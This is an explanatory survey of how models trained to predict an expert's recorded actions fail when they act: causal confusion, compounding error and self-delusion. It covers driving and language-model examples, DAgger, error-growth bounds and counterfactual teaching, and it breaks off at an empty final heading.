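# Failure modes when predictors trained on observed behavior are deployed as actors

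## From predicting an expert's actions to choosing one's own

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of someone doing it. It suits tasks that many people can perform but nobody can reduce to written rules, and driving is the standard example. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) dates the idea to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, an early neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands, to PilotNet, a much later network that learned from human demonstrations and controlled a vehicle on real roads.

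Such a model learns to predict what the driver will do next. Engineers turn it into a driver by having the car carry out those predictions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model able to predict a chess grandmaster's moves can likewise play chess. They add that skill at predicting a capable expert usually does not produce a comparably capable agent. This shortfall arises from what changes once the predictions control the car.

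### From a driver's logs to a self-driving car

Suppose a company wants a car to drive itself around a town. It mounts a camera behind the windscreen, hires a good driver, and records ten times a second what the camera sees and how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. The driver is the *expert*, the source of the recorded actions. An expert can also be a scripted controller or an already trained model (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The *learner* is the model that the company trains on the records and later allows to drive. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The driver also has a policy, but nobody can inspect it, and the records contain only samples of what it produces.

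*Behavior cloning* means training the learner's policy purely by predicting the recorded actions. For a choice among distinct actions, such as braking or not braking, the usual penalty on each recorded pair is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The penalty is zero if the model gave the driver's actual choice a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. For a continuous quantity such as the steering angle, a common penalty is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded values. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over all the pairs. In Santana's procedure, the software first breaks the recorded trips into separate pairs and shuffles them, so the penalty does not depend on what an action led to.

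Once the learner drives, the order of events matters again. The policy chooses an action based on the camera's current view, and the next view depends on how the car moves. One such run is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in the task is the task's *horizon*, written T. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute trip has a horizon of 3,000.

The company can test its model in two ways. In an *open-loop test*, it plays back trips that it kept out of training and compares the model's predictions with what the driver did. The recording follows the driver's route whatever the model predicts, so a bad prediction has no effect on the next frame. In a *closed-loop test*, the model drives, in a simulator or on a road, and the company scores what happens. Open-loop tests are popular because they are cheap and easy to reproduce, but Guan and colleagues warn that they often fail to measure whether a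 car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. They can also miss bad driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues observe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that two planned paths may be equally far from the expert's even though one is smooth and the other is full of needless hard braking. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic analysis of the gap between the two tests, in which open-loop scores for planned paths did not predict closed-loop performance.

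Part of that gap comes from *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the training records and those the learner meets when it acts. They differ because the learner's own actions, rather than the expert's, now help determine which situations come up.

### Three ways for the car to go wrong

In an example from de Haan and colleagues, the camera also records the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in nearly every recorded frame in which the driver is braking. A model that learns to brake when the light is on will therefore predict the driver very well, on both the training trips and unseen ones. On the road it fails, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light stays off until the model brakes. An identical model with the dashboard masked out has to use another cue, such as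 the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives well. Reliance on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it is called *causal confusion*, and it can make a model with more information drive worse.

Even if the dashboard is masked and the model attends to the right things, its steering will still be slightly off. Santana lists several reasons, including too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and delays in the controls. Suppose the car ends up a few inches to the right of where the driver would have been. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the logs contain few views from that position and few examples of how to get back. The model's next prediction is likely to be worse than its last, so the car moves further over and its views become even less like those in the logs. Yang and colleagues describe a small deviation like this building up until the car leaves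 the drivable area. This is called *compounding error*, because early mistakes lead to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. There are proofs about how fast the total error can grow with T.

The remaining failure occurs only when the records omit something the expert could see. The human driver could see a child on the kerb through the side window, but the camera could not, so in the logs the driver sometimes brakes on a street that looks empty. A model that only predicts the driver's actions is right to treat this braking as evidence of a hazard out of shot, and to predict that the driver will keep braking. When the same model drives, it gives braking on empty-looking streets a small probability because the driver occasionally braked there, and sooner or later the car brakes for no reason. The last few frames show that the car has just braked, so the model again infers a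 hazard and keeps braking. The reverse case is more dangerous. If there is a child and the car happens not to brake, the model can treat its own failure to brake as evidence that the road is clear.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *self-delusion* for when a model treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts, as if an informed expert had chosen it.

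A passenger might find it hard to tell the first and last of these cars apart, since both models brake in response to signs of braking. But their faults are different. The brake-light model is wrong about why the driver braked, since the dashboard light was never the reason. The other model correctly learned that the driver's braking on an empty street indicated a hazard, and its inference fails only because the driver is no longer the one pressing the pedal. Douglas and colleagues therefore argue that a larger model and more records of the same sort will not fix self-delusion, because the predictions were already correct. Compounding error requires neither fault. Any inaccuracy can set it off, and better predictions help by making this happen less often.

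In practice the failures overlap. A car that brakes on the wrong cue soon finds itself in situations the expert never entered, and de Haan and colleagues argue that causal confusion often causes problems that other researchers had attributed to distribution shift in general. The terminology is also confusing, because both causal confusion and self-delusion involve a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. In the dashboard case, the confounder is the driver's braking a moment earlier, which explains both the lit lamp and the foot still on the pedal. In the case of the child, it is the hidden hazard, which affects both what the driver does and what happens afterwards. Ortega and colleagues state that self-delusion is unrelated to the problem that observational confounding causes.

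### Seeing the wipers on and switching them on

The difference between the driver's braking and the learner's is the difference between conditioning and intervention. For example, someone who sees an oncoming car with its windscreen wipers running can conclude that it is raining up ahead, but they can't conclude anything about the weather from switching on their own wipers.

Suppose it rains on one trip in five and drivers run their wipers exactly when it rains. Then P(rain | wipers on) = 1. This is *conditioning*, in which the observer sees that the wipers are on without changing what normally causes people to use them. An *intervention*, written do(·), sets a variable from outside, so its value carries no information about its usual causes. Turning the wipers on this way leaves the probability of rain unchanged, so P(rain | do(wipers on)) = 0.2.

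The distinction applies to both the input and the output of the car's model. On the input side, an engineer could wire the dashboard light to a switch, turn it on and off at random, and watch the human driver. The driver would ignore the light, which would show that it is a false cue. De Haan and colleagues base their remedy on interventions of this kind. On the output side, the learner's own braking is an intervention, do(brake), so it should not change the model's estimate of the chance of a hidden child. What the camera shows afterwards is ordinary evidence, so if the car slows and a child steps out, the model may update on the child. Ortega and colleagues, who give the formal treatment, conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but never from the actions themselves.

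### Why language models belong here

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behavior cloning, and the match is exact. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the penalty is the same −ln π(a | s) as for the car. The experts are the people who wrote the text, whatever their skill. Actions have simpler consequences than in driving, because the chosen token is just added to the end of the text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes the same correspondence, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) had already stated it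 for teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the model always predicts from the true preceding text.

Teacher forcing resembles the open-loop test because the model predicts each token from the human author's preceding text, even if its earlier guesses were wrong. When the model later writes a thousand-token answer, it performs a rollout with T = 1,000, and every token after the first depends partly on the model's own earlier output.

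Self-delusion can also arise in language models, because the people who wrote their training text knew things they did not put on the page. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper, lacks the information, and happens to produce "Maxwell". In human writing, a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper usually comes from someone who has checked, so the model may go on to treat its own guess as an established fact and elaborate on it. The other two failures have counterparts in language models too, but experiments are needed to show how often any of the three occurs in current systems. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* disputes some researchers' suspicion that errors must accumulate in any long text generated by a model trained to predict text. It attributes the problem to how well models learn in practice, including their design and data.

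### What developers add after prediction

Today's assistants and agents are trained to do more than predict human text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) outlines the usual sequence. After pre-training, developers train the model on selected examples of instructions with good responses. This is still behavior cloning, but with more carefully chosen experts. Reinforcement learning commonly follows, and for agents much of it is *outcome-based*, meaning that the model attempts a task itself and a program, a person or another model scores the result. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, whether or not an expert would have taken them.

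OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training to make the model an assistant, and its review of the training data covers reinforcement learning environments. It also lists text generated by other models among the training data, so some of the "experts" the model learned to predict were other models.

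Agents that use tools over many steps are trained in a similar way. *QUEST* (2026) first trains a research agent to predict the next token in recorded runs, then applies outcome-based reinforcement learning, with part of the reward depending on whether the agent's claims pass a fact check. *TRACE* (2026) reports that outcome-based reinforcement learning has substantially improved mathematical problem solving where a program can check the answer, and that researchers have since extended it to agents. The recent driving systems that Yang and colleagues survey also begin with imitation and then refine the policy with other signals, including rewards and corrections from a stronger model.

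Training a pure predictor is one stage in building a modern agent. Findings about behavior cloning do not automatically apply to the finished agent, because a model trained partly on its own attempts has already encountered some of the situations its mistakes create.

Different kinds of evidence can establish different things about these failures. A proof can establish exactly when errors must grow with the horizon, but only under assumptions, such as that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which nobody can check for a human driver. In a simulator, researchers can add a single misleading cue, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect on driving, but the simulated world is much simpler than the real one. Records from real cars and robots capture real conditions, but they seldom show which fault came first when a vehicle left its lane. Some systems retrain on data that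 their own predictions have altered, and these show feedback over months of use rather than within one rollout. With language models, an experimenter can insert errors into the text and measure how much they harm the next answer. Logs of agents working on long tasks show the failures that users encounter, but the logs alone cannot show that cloning caused them, because the agents have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. The most direct test of a remedy is a training trial that corrects one model on its own mistakes and leaves a comparable model uncorrected, though the result is established only for the tasks and kind of correction in the trial.

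## What theory says about how errors accumulate

A model that labels a hundred unrelated photographs and gets each one wrong with probability ε makes about 100ε mistakes. A self-driving car does worse because its errors compound. Since 2010, theorists have tried to work out how much worse by comparing a model's error rate in situations the expert encountered with how badly it performs when it acts. Their answers range from no penalty for long tasks to errors that grow exponentially with task length, depending on what the model can represent, what kind of actions it takes and how consistent the expert is.

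### The quadratic worst case

Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, so that a complete failure costs T, and write J for a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound for behavior cloning that grows with the square of the horizon:

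J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The reasoning is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. If the learner and the expert start from the same place, they go through the same situations until the learner's first wrong action, so the error rate ε from the expert's situations applies until then. The expected number of disagreements over T steps is Tε, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. In the worst case, the learner never recovers and incurs a loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the chance by this loss gives a bound of T²ε.

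For a task of 100 steps, ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 100 mistakes, which is the same as failing at every step, so the bound guarantees nothing for a model that is 99% accurate on the expert's records. With ε = 0.001 the bound is 10. The photograph labeller would make on average 1 mistake at ε = 0.01 and 0.1 at ε = 0.001.

These bounds are pessimistic if errors are equally likely at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for that case. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is about 37 steps for ε = 0.01 and 4.9 for ε = 0.001. The general bound is higher because ε is only an average, so all the errors might fall on the first step, where each one ruins the whole run.

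In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to two examples in which the growth really is quadratic. In one, which they credit to Kääriäinen, a predictor generates a sequence from its own previous outputs. The example's formula for the expected number of mistakes follows if each slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip happens to correct them. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

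The quadratic penalty arises because ε is measured in situations the expert reaches, while the deployed learner faces situations its own actions lead to. If ε were measured in those situations instead, the expected number of disagreements would be Tε by definition.

### DAgger

An obvious remedy is to train the model on its own route. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways of doing this. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, using the situations that the earlier policies lead to. The five-minute car trip would need 3,000 of them. Their other method produces a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell wanted a single policy, and their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

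1. The expert performs the task, and behavior cloning on the records produces a first policy.
2. That policy performs the task while the software records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

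In step 2, the expert can make a random share of the decisions, because early policies make many mistakes and get into situations a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues report that letting the learner make every decision after the first round often works best in practice. In driving, for example, the learner steers while the expert only says how they would have steered, so the data include views from the wrong side of the lane and the steering needed to return.

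The guarantee depends on *recoverability*. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the car is a few inches off course and the expert needs five steps to straighten it, u is at most 5. If the wrong action sends the car down an embankment, u is close to T. For a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations *the policy itself* reaches,

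J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The argument starts with a run that the expert controls throughout. The learner then takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all T. Each change replaces one expert action with the learner's. The two actions differ with probability ε on average, and a difference adds at most u to the loss because the expert controls every later step. The T changes therefore add at most uTε in total.

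| Bound on extra cost when T = 100 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, T²ε | 100 | 10 |
| DAgger, uTε with u = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| DAgger, uTε with u = 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| DAgger, uTε with u = 100 | 100 | 10 |

The table somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's ε is a different quantity from cloning's and may well be larger, because one policy has to match the expert both on the normal route and in all the odd places that earlier policies ended up. The full guarantee also includes a constant that the table leaves out, and it needs a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. The last row shows that DAgger gains nothing when a single error is as bad as total failure. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise concludes that algorithms that query the expert cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case. Outside the worst case, Ross and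 colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

### When prediction alone is enough

For more than a decade, many theorists took these two bounds to mean that cloning pays a quadratic price for length and that querying an expert removes it. Foster, Block and Misra challenged this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They studied cloning with the −ln π(a | s) penalty, known as the log loss, and assumed that:

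- the expert is deterministic;
- the learner's model class, the set of policies that training can choose from, contains the expert's policy (theorists call this *realizability*);
- the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a neural network normally does.

Let n be the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n below the expert's. If a run has T steps and each can earn one point, R equals T and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a run can earn only a single point, for success at the end, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on T. For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that the learner's success rate is no more than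 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, and this holds for tasks of a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The proof considers whole runs. Summing −ln π(a | s) over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's entire sequence of choices. Minimizing the log loss therefore limits the probability q that the learner departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so moving from the expert's situations to the learner's adds nothing to the bound. A run with a departure loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rq.

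This result and the T²ε bound are compatible because they start from different information. Ross and Bagnell take a per-step error rate as given and ask how badly a policy with that rate could do. Foster, Block and Misra ask how good a policy becomes after training on n complete runs. In a 100-step task with one point per step, a learner that departs from the expert in one run out of a hundred has an expected loss of at most 1 point. If it makes a single wrong choice in each bad run, ε is 0.0001 and T²ε is also 1. If it is wrong at every step of the bad runs, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 100, but the expected loss is still at most 1. The per-step rate can be the same for a learner whose errors all fall in a few runs and one that makes an error in every run, and only the second kind comes close to the quadratic worst case. If a perfect policy is available, training on enough complete runs rules out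 the second kind.

Foster and colleagues show that a loss that counts wrong actions works as well as the log loss if the trained policy reproduces every recorded action. But real training usually stops a little short of that optimum, and the remaining error can then reduce performance up to T times as much under the counting loss as under the log loss.

In their experiments, the learner had the same network design as the expert, so realizability held. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In a simulated walking task the shortfall stayed roughly flat, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly, possibly because longer runs contain more data. In a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the learner did worse on longer strings. The researchers attributed this to the more complicated expert policy needed to close more brackets. These results support the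 theorem, but only in settings designed to meet its assumptions.

Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert gives no general advantage under these assumptions. For any algorithm, with or without queries, there is a problem with just two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which its shortfall is at least proportional to T/n, even though u is only 1. DAgger can still help when a policy has separate parameters for each step, because ln |Π| then grows with T and the quadratic penalty for cloning returns. It can also help when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to repair, because DAgger can learn the repair from the expert, while cloning has to learn the difficult move. Foster and colleagues call this last example somewhat contrived.

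### Experts who vary or slip

Human drivers don't always react the same way to the same view. When an expert is stochastic, meaning it chooses with some randomness, two of its own runs can differ, so a difference between the learner's run and the expert's is no longer a sign of error. The learner has to estimate probabilities, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. If each step is worth up to one point, the shortfall is of the order T√(ln |Π|/n), where T is the horizon and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Doubling the horizon without increasing the shortfall takes four times as many recorded runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

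Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, the data needed must grow with the square of the horizon, even if the learner can query the expert. The growth becomes linear again if no single action can change the expert's expected reward by much. When only success at the end counts, the amount of data needed still does not depend on the horizon.

The analysis so far assumes the learner should match the expert's behavior, including its randomness. But developers often want the expert's behavior without its mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this case with a good policy whose action is replaced at each step, with probability η, by a draw from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy actions but is judged against the clean policy.

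Being able to query the noisy expert greatly reduces the data needed for long tasks. With recorded runs alone, the data needed in the worst case grows like (1 − η)^(−T). If η = 0.01, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Its inverse, (1 − η)^T, is the chance that a run has no noise, so noise-free runs are very rare in long tasks. A learner that can query the expert doesn't need noise-free runs. It follows its own policy and asks for advice at each step, so bad advice doesn't throw the run off course and the noise averages out over many runs. The data it needs grows only polynomially with T.

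Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models. The tasks included adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with noise in a fifth of the expert's steps, and solving school mathematics problems with a teacher model made to answer very randomly. Their querying method did much better than cloning under heavy noise and about as well without noise. They offer this as a reason why *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes and a stronger teacher scores each token, often beats cloning the teacher's own answers. Their main theorems assume that the learner knows the amount and form of the noise. They relax this assumption only for experts that would be deterministic without the noise.

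### When the model cannot represent the expert

Realizability is the assumption that fails most easily. A model with only a forward camera cannot represent the policy of a driver who can also look out of the side window, and a company that trains a small model to copy a large one gives up realizability on purpose. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how next-token prediction performs when this assumption fails.

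The squared Hellinger distance, D² = Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the expert's. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the model and the expert assign to a text x, and the sum runs over all possible texts. D² is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the best model in the class has D² = ε² on texts of T tokens. In some cases, log-loss training produces a model whose D² is at least of the order ε²T, up to a ceiling, however much data it has. If the best available D² is 0.0001, training may end up near 0.01 for texts of 100 tokens and at the ceiling for texts of 10,000. The resulting loss in quality can scale with D rather than D², so it grows more slowly, with the square root of the length.

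Training can pass over the best model. Suppose model A is perfect except on one text in ten thousand, where it gives every token far too little probability, while model B is slightly wrong about every token of every text. The log loss adds a penalty for each token of the rare text, so A's average loss grows with the text length T and can exceed B's. Training then selects B, although A would almost always write exactly as the expert does.

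Changing the per-token loss does not solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can lose a factor proportional to T, measured in D². This includes some methods that query the expert, such as forward training. However, the example used in the proof has a class of models without shared parameters, and the best model in that class is only 2^(−T) away from the expert. For T = 100 that is less than one part in 10^30, and an error a hundred times larger would still be undetectable. The theorem is therefore little evidence that real models lose much quality in this way. The result for the log loss is more worrying because it does not depend on such a tiny gap.

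The training data contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidate models on entire texts, keeps the loss to a constant factor at any length, but it is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can match it, even for a simple family of models.

### Continuous actions

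A model that chooses among tokens can match the expert's choice exactly, but a model that outputs a steering angle almost never will. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a simple smooth function. After n examples, the learner can come within about 1/n of the right value everywhere, yet it has zero probability of getting a new value exactly right. Under the log-loss guarantee, any departure from a deterministic expert counts as a failed run, so for exact steering angles q is 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

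Small errors can grow exponentially even in a forgiving system. The researchers chose systems with *exponential stability*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, half of it is gone within seven steps. The systems were stable in this sense both when left alone and when the expert controlled them. The researchers constructed problems in which the learner's error when acting, after T steps, is at least of the order of 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

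The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other, and the learner has too few demonstrations to determine which system it is in. Any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations well is therefore unstable in at least one of the systems, where its small errors compound. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, standard cloning drifted badly, and a policy that did nothing ended up with less error than every learned policy.

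Under the T²ε bound, a model ten times more accurate can run about 3.2 times as long before reaching the same total error. If errors instead grow exponentially, by 5% a step, the same improvement allows only 47 more steps, however long the task already was.

The lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the final policy is smooth, responds only to the current state and adds the same kind of randomness everywhere. Policies that violate one of these conditions can have lower error. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But for some problems where the system is unstable when left alone, no method can avoid exponential error from ordinary demonstrations. These results describe worst cases. In the walking simulation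 that Foster and colleagues used, which also has continuous actions, error did not grow with length.

One remedy, already common in robotics, is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the situation once, predicts several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable on its own. Observing less often helps in the systems described above because the harm comes from the learned policy reacting to its own errors. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system's natural stability has time to damp the error.

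Many robot arms meet the condition because the learned policy only sets a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. A car with its steering wheel held still does not, because nothing returns it to the middle of the lane after a knock. For systems without this stability, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The records then show how the expert responds when slightly off course. This is much of what DAgger collects, but the expert doesn't have to be queried again after each round of training. The proof holds only if the expert can recover from such disturbances. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as the repeated-query methods, and on a simulated humanoid those methods sometimes did worse than adding noise.

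### Does success decay exponentially with length?

A much simpler argument, popular in discussions of language models, is usually that if each token is right with probability p, then t tokens are all right with probability p^t, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun as an example of speculation that error accumulation is a fundamental limit of generating text token by token.

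The length at which the chance of success falls to one half follows from setting p^t = 0.5 and taking logarithms:

t = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

For p = 0.99 this gives about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 about 693. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore allows a task about ten times as long, a far larger gain than in the quadratic or exponential cases. The formula does not model compounding errors, where one mistake makes the next more likely. It counts the run as lost at the first mistake, so later changes in the error rate do not affect the result.

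The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the per-step error rate is constant, and the log-loss result shows how this can fail. Suppose training on complete runs reduces the chance of any error in a run to 5%, whatever the run length. The per-step success rate p is then about 0.9995 for 100-step runs and 0.99995 for 1,000-step runs. Someone who measured p on the short task and applied the formula to the long one would predict 61% success instead of 95%. This result applies only to models that were trained on runs of the longer length and can represent the expert. A model that has to continue far beyond anything in its training has no such guarantee, and its error rate may rise.

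The other assumption is that the model never corrects itself. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.2. In the long run it is on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time, and this share does not fall as the task gets longer. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 0.00004. With recovery, an error lasts five steps on average, so the model loses about five steps in every hundred. This is similar to the row for u = 5 in the table, except that here the model makes the repair itself.

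Researchers have to measure how often language models make errors and how often they notice and fix them. If the error rate is constant, the formula does hold for tasks in which any error is final, such as sending an irreversible payment.

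## Why a model can mistake its own actions for evidence

Even a model that predicts the expert perfectly can fall into self-delusion when it acts, if the expert knew something that the records omit.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the fault with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement opens the box with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In every recorded game, the expert opens either box 1 or box 2 and finds the prize, so a frog never appears in the records.

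A model trained on these records predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box a, the model predicts a prize with certainty, P(prize | a) = 1, and is always right.

Suppose the same model now plays the game and picks a box at random, following its prediction of 1/2 for each. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. But the true chance is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

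The two answers come from different ways of updating beliefs about the arrangement, θ. If the expert took action a and the outcome was o, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the model chose the action itself, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a under arrangement θ. For opening box 1, this term is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2, so the choice alone identifies where the prize is. That inference is invalid for the model because its choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on θ. The outcome term stays in the update with or without the intervention. Once the action term is removed, a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2. A model that keeps the action term cannot draw that conclusion,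 because its action has already ruled out box 2 and the frog rules out box 1, so no possible arrangement remains.

We can tell which term to remove only if we know which way the causes run. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be right to predict a prize after its own choice. The records of that game would be identical to those of the original, so no amount of such data can show which update is correct.

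### Repeated choices and Thompson sampling

In longer tasks the false evidence accumulates. Ortega and colleagues use a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among five arms with unknown payout rates. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model has learned all these numbers but isn't told which arm is best.

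Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. If the action term stays in, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing payout multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% even though the pull won nothing, which makes the model more likely to pull it again. Without the action term, the probability falls to about 8%.

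Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of update. With the action term, the model found the best arm in one run and settled on wrong arms in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and collected five payouts. Without the term, the model tried more arms at first and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic of the updates explains their results.

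Without the action term, the imitator follows a well-known decision method called *Thompson sampling*. At each step, the software randomly draws one hypothesis about the hidden fact, in proportion to its current probability, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the probabilities using the outcome. The method explores because it sometimes draws unlikely hypotheses, and it explores less as evidence builds up. Ortega and colleagues derive it as the correct way to imitate an expert whose knowledge is hidden, and state that under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy.

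### Counterfactual teaching

A neural network has no formula with a term an engineer could delete, so it has to learn not to treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure for this. The software draws a hidden fact and shows it to the expert but not to the learner. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction. The sampled action takes effect and enters the history. The expert also states what it would have done at that point, and the software uses this answer only to compute the learner's penalty, which is −ln of the probability the learner gave to it, before discarding it.

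This is *counterfactual teaching*, because the learner's score depends on an action that nobody took. Predictions of observations can be trained on what actually happened. The method works because every action in the history came from a learner that had no access to the hidden fact. Those actions carry no information about that fact beyond what the earlier observations gave, so a model that fits these histories well does not treat them as further evidence.

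The procedure closely resembles DAgger but addresses a different problem. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions of the expert become exact. Self-delusion persists even when those predictions are exact, so an expert's answers are still necessary.

Recordings cannot replace the expert here. If the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the learner practising on it picks box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording in which an expert did open box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. Even a complete collection of recordings has this problem, and Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2021 that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden fact. How to build such assumptions into training was then an open problem.

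In a conversation, the model writes some of the tokens and the user writes the others. Only the user's tokens are evidence about what the user knows or wants, so the model needs to treat the same token differently depending on who wrote it. Since either could write any token, the model would have to learn both treatments for every token.

The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes were glass, the model would see the prize before choosing, and its choice would give it no further evidence about where the prize is. P(prize | θ, a) and P(prize | θ, do(a)) would then be equal. Ortega and colleagues note that in many real tasks the observations are rich enough to nearly reveal the hidden fact. The danger is greatest where observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

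### When an informed expert can be imitated at all

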